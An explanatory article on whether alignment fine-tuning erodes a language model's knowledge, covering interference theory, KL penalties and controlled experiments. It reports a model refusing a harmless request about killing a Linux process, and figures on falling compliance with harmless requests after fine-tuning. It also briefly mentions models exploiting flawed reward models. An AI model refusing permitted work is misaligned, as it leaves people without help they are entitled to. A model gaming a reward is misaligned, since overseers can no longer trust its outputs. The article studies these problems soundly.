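# Loss of model knowledge from fine-tuning for alignment, and when limited access or compute favours alternatives

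## What fine-tuning for alignment does, and what counts as lost knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually train one in two phases. The first uses an enormous body of text. The second, called fine-tuning for alignment, uses far less material and trains the model to follow instructions, give useful answers and refuse dangerous requests. "Alignment" means the fit between what a model does and what people want from it. Fine-tuning changes some or all of the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output. These weights also hold what the model learned in the first phase, so researchers worry that fine-tuning for alignment can damage that knowledge.

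Many people who want to change how a model behaves cannot fine-tune it, because its owner keeps the weights private or because they cannot afford the training. They can only change the model's instructions, the way it picks its words, or the text it returns.

### From pretraining to an aligned model

In pretraining, the model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make each next token a little easier to predict. This produces a base model, which only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, and then went on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and fragments of web-page metadata.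 The model had learned the fact but had not yet been trained to stop after giving it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on different text. Developers collect prompts with example answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to reproduce the answers. One pair might be the question "Who was president of the United States in 2006?" and the reply "George W. Bush." After training on enough pairs, the model answers new questions in the same manner. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

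Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the example answer with a judgement. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then generates answers of its own and shifts towards those that score well. If people tend to like Bush's name with his dates in office better than the bare name, the dates become more likely. A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and hard optimisation finds its flaws, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point:

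$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities of $\pi$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised.

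Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs, a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the frozen copy. Only the gap counts. Lambert points out that both probabilities tend to fall, the rejected answer's faster, so a correct sentence about Bush can become less likely even though the data mark it as the better one. How much this matters in practice nobody knows well. DPO in its basic form also learns from a fixed set of answers, often from other models, whereas RLHF works on-policy, that is, on text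 from the very model in training. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same Llama base with SFT, DPO and some further reinforcement learning, completes the 2006 prompt in two sentences: Bush was president, and he served two terms, with the dates.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can carry out any of these steps while training far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, and trains only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A variant called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in compressed form. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that QLoRA brought the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model below 48 gigabytes, though its developers did not establish that it matches full fine-tuning at that size.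 Removing the added matrices restores the base model exactly. While they are in place, however, the model computes with $W + BA$ and can do worse on things the base model did well.

Current recipes have more stages than this. Developers now add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and some train several specialist models and then distil them into one. The order of the stages also varies. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, puts RLHF last so that the model has less time to exploit a flawed reward, and uses on-policy reinforcement learning for that stage instead of DPO.

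The amount of alignment training has also grown, which affects how much knowledge a model might lose. For the largest InstructGPT model, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation for SFT and 60 for RLHF, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together, SFT and RLHF used less than 2 per cent of the pretraining figure. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives this small share as a reason to think that such training mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already has, since it has little capacity to teach new ones. Lambert accepts this for light training but doubts it for today's leading models, where reinforcement learning takes a growing share of total training compute. Measurements of knowledge loss from 2022 therefore reflect fairly light training. Heavier training could erase more knowledge, or it could restore some of what earlier stages weakened.

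### Forgetting and the alignment tax

A model forgets when further training makes it worse at something it could do before. Severe forgetting is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as interference, in which an update that helps with a new task disturbs the internal representations that earlier tasks depend on.

The alignment tax is narrower, referring to the general ability a model loses through alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues used the phrase for the declines they saw after RLHF on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Mixing some pretraining text into the RLHF step greatly reduced these declines without lowering human raters' approval of the model. These early declines are hardly evidence of lost facts, because SQuAD and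 DROP include the passage with the answer in the prompt, and neither HellaSwag nor translation mainly tests stored facts.

The starting point of a comparison matters just as much. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) took seven models that their makers had already aligned and trained them further on legal and medical material. The forgetting they measured is only analogous to an alignment tax, because any loss from the original alignment was already present in their baseline.

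### Four things that "lost knowledge" can mean

The clearest case of lost knowledge is a fact the model no longer gives. Before training, it completes the 2006 sentence with Bush. Afterwards, it gives another name or none, however the question is worded. Researchers test for this with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without consulting a document, and compare accuracy before and after training. PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, comes close to testing pure recall. MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, tests recall less directly because many of its questions also need reasoning.

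A model can also keep its facts but get worse at working with them. For example, it may still produce Bush's name but fail to work out how many years he had left in office. Researchers usually measure such skills with school mathematics problems (GSM8K), short programming tasks (HumanEval), reading comprehension and translation. Published scores often combine facts and skills. Thede and colleagues group PopQA and MMLU-Pro with mathematics and programming tests as "parametric knowledge and skills". On that combined measure, SFT on legal data lowered the Llama models' scores by 4.3 per cent and those of Google's Gemma models by 11.3 per cent. Most of the drop came from mathematics and code, so it should not be read as mainly a loss of facts.

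Confidence can come apart from accuracy while accuracy stays where it was. Suppose a model gives a hundred answers and assigns each a probability of 90 per cent. If 90 are right, it is well calibrated; if 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points, and a user who relied on its confidence to decide which answers to check has lost something real. A calibration curve shows this by sorting answers into bands of confidence and plotting, for each band, the share that turned out correct. Perfect calibration is the diagonal. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

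$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

which averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bands, weighting each by its number of answers $n_b$ out of the total $N$. There is some reason to expect trouble here from preference training, since Lambert lists confident-sounding answers that help nobody among the ways in which a model can score well on a flawed reward. Many studies of forgetting skip the question all the same. Thede and colleagues track hedging, meaning how often a model qualifies what it says, but calibration is not on their list of measures.

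A fine-tuned model may also withhold an answer that it could still give. Lambert reproduces a reply from 2023, the period of Llama 2, to a user who asked how to kill a Linux process, which is a routine way of stopping a program. The model refused on the grounds that harming living beings is wrong, but later in the same reply it recommended several tools for managing processes, including the `kill` command, so the knowledge was still in the weights. Lambert adds that deployment settings, such as the hidden instructions a provider puts before each conversation, also contributed to refusals of this sort, so training was not the only cause. This behaviour is measured as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, which can change considerably with fine-tuning. After SFT on legal data, compliance with incomplete but harmless requests fell by 17.5 per cent in Thede and colleagues' Llama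 models and by 54.9 per cent in their Gemma models.

An ordinary accuracy test scores a refusal as a wrong answer, so withheld knowledge looks like lost knowledge unless someone counts the refusals separately. Even a separate count can be misread as evidence of lost knowledge. In their own small experiment, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, treat more frequent refusals of harmless questions as a sign of impaired knowledge.

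Researchers can tell the cases apart by trying to recover the answer. If rewording the question, adding a few worked examples to the prompt or briefly retraining the model restores the old performance, the information had survived. Work reported by Hou and colleagues uses the term "spurious forgetting" for these recoverable drops, in which the model becomes worse at handling the form of a task but keeps the underlying knowledge. Failure to recover an answer is weaker evidence that the information is lost, because a better prompt may still exist.

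Averages hide these changes. After legal training, one of Thede and colleagues' models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next with 80 billion parameters, gained 0.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 0.7 per cent on a test of instruction following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4 per cent. These changes are relative to the starting score, so a 16.4 per cent fall would take a model from 50 per cent accuracy to about 42. Thede and colleagues would also count shorter or plainer answers as forgetting where they make the model worse to use, though they grant that not every such change is harmful. That is a reasonable way to audit a product, but answering only "George W. Bush" does not mean the model has lost any knowledge.

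### The case against fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues give three reasons to avoid fine-tuning. It degrades knowledge, because new training may overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. It requires too much computation, and collecting good data takes too much human work. It is also impossible on closed models, which users can reach only through the provider's service, because the provider does not give access to the weights. They claim that every traditional method has at least one of these problems.

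These claims need to be assessed separately. Experiments can test whether knowledge degrades, and the answer may differ for each of the four meanings above. Cost depends on the size of the model and how often people will use it. Pan and colleagues concede in a footnote that adapters such as LoRA can significantly reduce the cost of computing, which leaves the need for data and the lack of access to closed models as objections. The claim about access is too strong, because a provider can fine-tune a model for a customer without releasing its weights, and some have sold this service.

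Pan and colleagues motivate the alternatives with the idea that alignment is superficial, meaning that it mostly selects a style and format from what the base model can already do. This is in tension with the claim that fine-tuning for alignment causes a loss of knowledge, since selecting a style and format should not destroy much. Both claims can hold only if the change people want is shallow but the training that produces it changes the model more than necessary, which would need to be demonstrated.

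The survey also describes drawbacks of methods that avoid retraining. They usually slow down every reply, and some of those that alter a model's internal state may harm its general ability. The model also has to be good enough to respond to them, which may mean that somebody has already fine-tuned it. Many users are therefore choosing between training an aligned model further and steering it as it is.

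### Levels of access and the alternatives they allow

A person's options depend on how much of the model they can access. Someone with the full weights and enough hardware, for example after downloading an open-weight model, can fine-tune the model, inspect its internal state and alter that state during generation. Some services return text along with probabilities for the most likely next tokens, or the raw scores behind those probabilities, called logits. Users can draw a calibration curve from these values and, if the service exposes enough of them, change which token comes next, but they can't train the model. Other services return only text.

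The alternatives to retraining form three families:

- Changing the input means putting instructions, worked examples or retrieved documents into the prompt, and it works at every level of access.
- Changing the decoding means intervening while the model generates, by adjusting its logits, by searching among partial answers or by adding a chosen direction to its internal state (activation steering, which needs the weights).
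- Changing the output means filtering, correcting or choosing among finished answers, as in best-of-N, where a scoring model picks the best of N attempts, and text alone is enough for it.

Pan and colleagues classify models only as open or closed, and their comparison marks all decoding methods as unusable on closed models. But they also describe a method that uses two small models to compute a correction to the logits, then applies it to a larger model whose weights are inaccessible. Such a method needs only the larger model's token scores, so more methods can be used on a closed model that exposes those scores than on one that returns only text.

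## Theory: why alignment training can disturb what a model knew

Fine-tuning can damage a model's knowledge because a neural network uses the same weights for very many answers rather than storing each fact separately. A change that improves one answer can therefore alter others, including answers to questions that never appeared in the alignment data. Whether it does depends on which direction training moves the weights and how far.

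### Interference between old and new training

Let $L_A$ be the old loss, which measures how badly the model does on what it learned in pretraining, and let $L_B$ be the alignment loss. The gradient $\nabla L_B$ points in the direction in which $L_B$ rises fastest, so training moves the weights $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A Taylor expansion gives the effect on the old loss:

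$$L_A(\theta-\eta\nabla L_B)-L_A(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_B\;+\;\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla L_B^{\top}H_A\nabla L_B$$

The first term depends on the angle between the two gradients. If they point in broadly the same direction, the old loss falls along with the new one, which *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls synergy. If they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises, which is interference. If they are at right angles, the term is zero. The second term contains the Hessian $H_A$, a matrix that describes how sharply the old loss curves as the weights change.

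For small steps the first term normally dominates, because $\eta^2$ is much smaller than $\eta$. But at a minimum of $L_A$ the gradient $\nabla L_A$ is zero and only the curvature term remains. Pretraining runs for so long that Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat the remaining gradient as negligible. If $\Delta$ is the whole distance and direction the weights travel during fine-tuning, they estimate forgetting as

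$$\frac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H_A\Delta=\frac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature along the direction of travel. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage, but a long move along a flat direction costs almost nothing.

The pretraining loss $L_A$ averages over a vast number of texts whose gradients can cancel, so its gradient can be near zero even when the gradients for individual facts are not. A single step can therefore improve the model's recall of some facts and damage its recall of others while the average loss hardly changes.

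A model with two weights illustrates how alignment training can disturb what a model knew. The model computes a score by multiplying each weight by the matching input number and adding the results. Its weights are (1, 0). A fact has the input (1, 0) and a correct score of 1, which the model gives. An alignment example has the input (0.6, 0.8) and a score of 0.6, which the developers want to raise to 1.6. Training moves the weights along (0.6, 0.8), the direction in which this score rises fastest, and a move of length 1 changes them to (1.6, 0.8). The alignment score is now 1.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6, but the fact's score has also risen to 1.6, an error of 0.6. If the alignment input had been (0, 1), a move of the same length would have changed the weights to (1, 1) and left the fact's score at 1.

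With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\text{score}-1)^2$ for the fact, the first-order term is zero because the model began at the minimum. All the damage comes from the curvature term, which is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. Comparing the two loss gradients beforehand would have shown no conflict. If training covers the same distance in two equal moves, the first adds 0.045 to the fact's loss, all from curvature. The second adds 0.135, two thirds of it from the first-order term, because the fact's loss is no longer at its minimum.

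The model could have fit both examples, since the weights (1, 1.25) also give the alignment example a score of 1.6 and leave the fact at 1. Plain gradient training did not reach these weights because it took the shortest path to the alignment target. Orthogonal Gradient Descent, one of the methods that *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) reviews, would have reached them. It removes the part of each update that would change stored outputs, which here keeps the first weight fixed. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* shows that this kind of projection removes first-order forgetting on every task whose gradient the developer has stored. The $\eta^2$ term remains, and a developer cannot store a gradient for everything a large model has learned.

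Real models, too, can reach the same alignment loss with different amounts of damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trained four models of about a billion parameters on a dialogue dataset at several learning rates. At equal training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Early in training, the drift in a model's internal representations grew in proportion to the learning rate, while the reduction in loss grew less than proportionally, so higher learning rates caused more drift for the same reduction in loss. Rofin and colleagues compared models by their loss on the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much a lower learning rate worsens results on new alignment prompts.

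The gradient also doesn't fully determine how the weights will change. *A Step Towards Forgetting* points out that the applied update includes momentum from earlier steps and scales each weight's step separately. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but an optimiser that doubles the step in the first weight turns the second gradient into (2, −1), which is not at right angles to (1, 1).

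Evidence is mixed on whether a model forgets more when alignment data differ more from what it learned before. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trained networks of resistors on one task and then on another, which ranged from identical to exactly reversed. Forgetting was greatest for the reversed task. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) cites other studies in which tasks of intermediate similarity interfered most. These findings can both hold because a reversed task is still related to the original, with the same inputs but opposite answers. Unrelated tasks may interfere less because they use different directions in the weights. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the gradient of DPO in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*.

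### What the KL penalty protects

The KL penalty in RLHF offers some protection against this damage. The RLHF objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is an average over a collection of alignment prompts, $D$. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 use a penalty of this form. For each prompt there is an exact best distribution of answers:

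$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that $\pi^*$ is optimal. For a fixed prompt, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. The paper then rearranges the formula for $\pi^*$ to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. $Z(x)$ cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. This derivation gives the DPO loss and explains why it has the same optimum as RLHF.

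Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question with A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time, and these probabilities roughly match how often each answer is right. If the reward model rates the answers equally, the optimum keeps the 60–40 split. If it rates A one point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^2$, about 7.4, and A's probability rises to 92 per cent. A is still right only about 60 per cent of the time. Preference training can therefore damage calibration even when it reaches its optimum exactly and there is no interference between weights.

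The result would be worse without the KL penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show that maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, even when the reward reflects human preferences perfectly. They interpret the optimum with the penalty as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

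None of this applies directly to prompts outside $D$, because they do not appear in the objective. If the model were a lookup table with a separate entry for each prompt, the other entries could stay as they were. In a network, prompts share weights, so training on $D$ can also change the outputs for other prompts. In the two-weight model, the weights (1.6, 0.8) and (1, 1.25) give the alignment example the same score, so a penalty computed on that example is the same for both, though only one pair gets the fact right.

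Ouyang and colleagues encountered this limit in 2022 with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They measured the penalty against the pretrained GPT model and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times its default, but the reading-comprehension scores still did not fully recover and the reward fell considerably. Mixing in pretraining text helped more, as the formula for interference would suggest, because doing so adds $L_A$ itself to the training objective.

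A KL penalty can also limit changes on other prompts if developers compute it on those prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which Alibaba's Qwen3-8B learned to answer follow-up questions about its own behaviour. The penalty was computed on general chat data instead of those questions, and the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts stayed essentially unchanged. Ordinary chat contains few obscure facts, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model retained them.

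*TMS* (2026) proves a guarantee for whatever prompts a tester cares about. Let $D_{\mathrm{eval}}$ be those test prompts, $\pi_0$ the base model, and let each answer receive a score between 0 and 1. Then

$$\big|\text{change in average score}\big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{eval}}}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)}$$

If the divergence is 0.02 on every test prompt, accuracy cannot change by more than 20 percentage points. The same argument supports a bound half that size for scores in this range. At a divergence of 0.5, the stated bound reaches 100 points and so allows any change in accuracy. The theorem also requires the divergence on the test prompts, whereas RLHF controls it on the alignment prompts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting elsewhere, but this is a pattern found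 in experiments that the theorem does not explain.

### How training on unknown facts can teach guessing

Supervised fine-tuning can also do harm when its examples contain facts the base model never learned. Suppose an example answer gives the birth year of a minor composer about whom the base model learned nothing. Making that year more probable lowers the training loss, but the model has no stored association from which to produce it. The model can still lower the loss by learning the form of such answers, which is a plausible year stated without hedging.

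Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this response an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in\mathrm{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, such as a model answer or a reward. $P_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the single distribution of answers that does best across all the unfamiliar examples, whatever the question. In supervised fine-tuning it simply matches how often each answer occurs among them. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model learns this distribution during training and falls back on it when a user asks about something unfamiliar.

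They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct letters for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D, and in another they were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of letters for the unfamiliar questions in its training set. Since only the unfamiliar examples differed between the sets, this is good evidence that they determine a model's fallback answers to unfamiliar questions.

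A similar experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training examples were labelled "I don't know", the model learned to give that response instead. When Kang and colleagues assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model's responses no longer reflected its knowledge. That training could hide knowledge by making the model refuse questions it could answer, because the labels did not link refusals to the questions it could not.

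In reinforcement learning, the reward changes how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. In one setup, a correct answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. If a guess is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $5p-3$, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above 0. When abstaining instead scored 0, guessing was better only if $p$ exceeded 0.6. On unfamiliar questions, the trained models guessed under the first reward and abstained under the second.

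The minimisation shows which fixed response is best, but it does not prove that a network will learn to give it. With enough repetition, a model may instead memorise the unfamiliar facts. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on this case from an experiment that varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. A model that has learned to guess has not necessarily forgotten anything. It may still answer every familiar question correctly but have become less honest about unfamiliar ones.

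### Why longer pretraining might make a model more fragile

The curvature formula implies that the same fine-tuning can affect two models very differently. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. They gave the same kind of instruction tuning to several checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before tuning, more pretraining always helped. After tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse on an instruction-following test than the one stopped at 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on science questions. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

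Adding random noise to the weights of much smaller models separated sensitivity from the choice of fine-tuning data. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first, pretraining improved the models faster than their sensitivity grew. Beyond some point, sensitivity grew faster, and further pretraining made the noised models worse.

Springer and colleagues prove this pattern for a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. The network learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the error. It also enlarges the matrices, so noise in one matrix is multiplied by larger numbers in the other. This adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the error, where $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5.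 Learning a feature of strength 1 removes 1 from the error and adds 0.5, so the error falls. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1, so the error rises. Every later feature is weaker, so the disturbed network keeps getting worse.

The paper proves a related result for fine-tuning. If the new task differs enough from the old one and nothing limits how far the weights move, extra pretraining eventually makes performance on the old task worse after fine-tuning. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights delays this, but the model then learns the new task less well. The paper calls the outcome inevitable, but that claim applies only to the linear network and its assumptions. In the same study, OLMo-7B showed no catastrophic overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens.

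The number of tokens may not be the cause either. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so the OLMo checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in tokens. Rofin and colleagues propose this decay as the cause. In a valley with curvature $h$, each gradient step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta h$, so the weights move away from the bottom if $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. A lower learning rate therefore allows the weights to settle in a sharper valley, where later changes do more damage. In SmolLM, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose when it fell, and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same stage. This evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, and the $2/\eta$ threshold is not proved for the optimisers used on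 language models. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished with the learning rate at zero and still grew more sensitive with more tokens, so the length of training may matter too.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that curvature itself affects forgetting. Watts and colleagues gave OLMo-2-1B a further 50 billion tokens of pretraining with an optimiser that favours flat regions, and compared it with a model trained with the standard optimiser for the same stage. After equal progress in fine-tuning, forgetting in the first model was 31 per cent lower with mathematics data and 35 per cent lower with instruction data. There was no improvement with music data, and they have no explanation for this.

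### How well the formulas predict forgetting

The optimum of the RLHF objective, the *TMS* bound and the theorems on linear networks are proved, so they hold whenever their assumptions do. The interference formula is reliable only near the starting weights. It gave the exact answer in the two-weight example because the fact's loss is quadratic there. A language model's loss isn't quadratic, and fine-tuning may move the weights far outside the region where a quadratic approximates it well.

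Watts and colleagues checked the curvature formula on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. It usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning. The estimate was close for low fine-tuning learning rates and short pretraining, but became looser as either increased. Today's large models undergo long pretraining, a condition in which the formula was inaccurate. The tendency to overestimate was also observed only in these small models, so the formula isn't guaranteed to give an upper bound for others.

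Even an accurate formula would be hard to use as a forecast, because it requires $\Delta$, the path that fine-tuning takes, and the curvature along that path. The path depends on the data, the optimiser and the learning rate, and is known only after training. Rofin and colleagues judged that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the usual measure of sharpness, takes too much compute to calculate for large models, so they used the effect of random noise instead. The KL bound also requires answers from the finished model, and by then a tester could measure its accuracy directly.

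Finally, $L_A$ is an average over pretraining text, most of which does not test rare facts. A rise of 0.1 could come from slightly worse predictions of ordinary prose, with every fact intact, or from large errors on a small share of the text.

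## Controlled experiments that measure the loss

The formulas cannot predict which answers will get worse, so researchers run the same tests on a model before and after training. The first large experiments of this kind on assistants date from 2022. They used models far weaker than today's, and their results conflicted.

### Early results from OpenAI and Anthropic

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with versions trained with SFT alone or with both SFT and RLHF. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 69.8 on SQuAD, the SFT version 65.9 and the RLHF version 52.0. The score for French-to-English translation, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 39.9 to 35.1 after SFT and 26.6 after RLHF. Some scores rose, such as accuracy on a test of whether a statement follows from a passage, which RLHF raised from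 61 to 71 per cent. These RLHF figures come from training without the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into its final recipe. Including that text brought the SQuAD score back to 69.9.

Part of the drop may come from the form of the answers. DROP asks for counts and comparisons drawn from a passage, and SFT lowered the largest model's score on it from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt contained no worked examples. With four example passages in the prompt, the model scored 35.9 after SFT and 35.3 before it. DROP's scoring counts the words that an answer shares with the reference, so a correct answer wrapped in a polite sentence loses marks, and the examples show the model how brief to be. Answer format can't explain the whole drop, because the RLHF version still scored 7.5 points below GPT-3 when the prompt included the examples.

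*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) averaged scores on seven tests for models of up to 52 billion parameters. RLHF made the small models clearly worse. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it improved the average when the prompt had no worked examples and left the average unchanged when the prompt had some. The paper's answer to whether alignment training compromises a model's capabilities was "an almost-categorical no". But a few examples gave the base model the same advantage, so RLHF had probably made the large models better at recognising what kind of answer was needed, without adding knowledge. TriviaQA, the test closest to pure recall of facts, was the only one of the seven on which the large models did not improve.

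OpenAI and Anthropic got opposite results on HellaSwag. Without worked examples, the largest InstructGPT model's score fell from 78.1 to 74.3 per cent, while Anthropic's large models improved. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already lowered InstructGPT's score to 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic's fine-tuning had no supervised stage. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning caused the drop, although the two laboratories' models differed in many other ways.

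Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either. Bai and colleagues warned that experiments on small models could be misleading about large ones, but the largest InstructGPT model lost the most on SQuAD, nearly 18 points, while the two smaller models lost 10 or 11. Hou and colleagues summarise a later study in which forgetting during instruction tuning worsened with model size between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

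### What happens to facts the model already knew

Most of the 2022 tests measured skills. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" (Ernest Holmes). To find out what the model knew before training, they put each question to it under ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they recorded one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the questions into four groups:

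- HighlyKnown (24 per cent of the questions): the greedy answer was right under all ten prompts.
- MaybeKnown (23 per cent): the greedy answer was right under some of them.
- WeaklyKnown (17 per cent): the greedy answer was never right, but at least one sampled answer was.
- Unknown (36 per cent): all 170 answers were wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned the known answers quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed this accuracy. After 50 passes the model reproduced every training answer, and the more unknown facts it had learned, the worse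 it did on the outside questions.

A straight line describes these runs well:

$$\text{accuracy}\;\approx\;36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown examples. The linear fit accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy. In this fit, learning unknown facts lowered accuracy slightly more than learning known ones raised it. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model answer wrongly about who founded a company.

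Training on one group at a time shows what happened to the facts the model had known best. The figures are accuracy on HighlyKnown questions that were not in the training data:

| Training questions | At the early peak | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown only | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown only | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 98.0 | 95.5 |

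Accuracy fell by 40 points on facts the model had previously given under every prompt, but only when every training fact was unknown and the model was trained on each one 50 times. With the natural mixture, in which over a third of the facts were unknown, the same long training reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. Training on MaybeKnown questions instead of HighlyKnown ones raised accuracy on other half-known facts from 60.1 to 69.9 per cent at the early peak in accuracy, with almost no loss on well-known facts.

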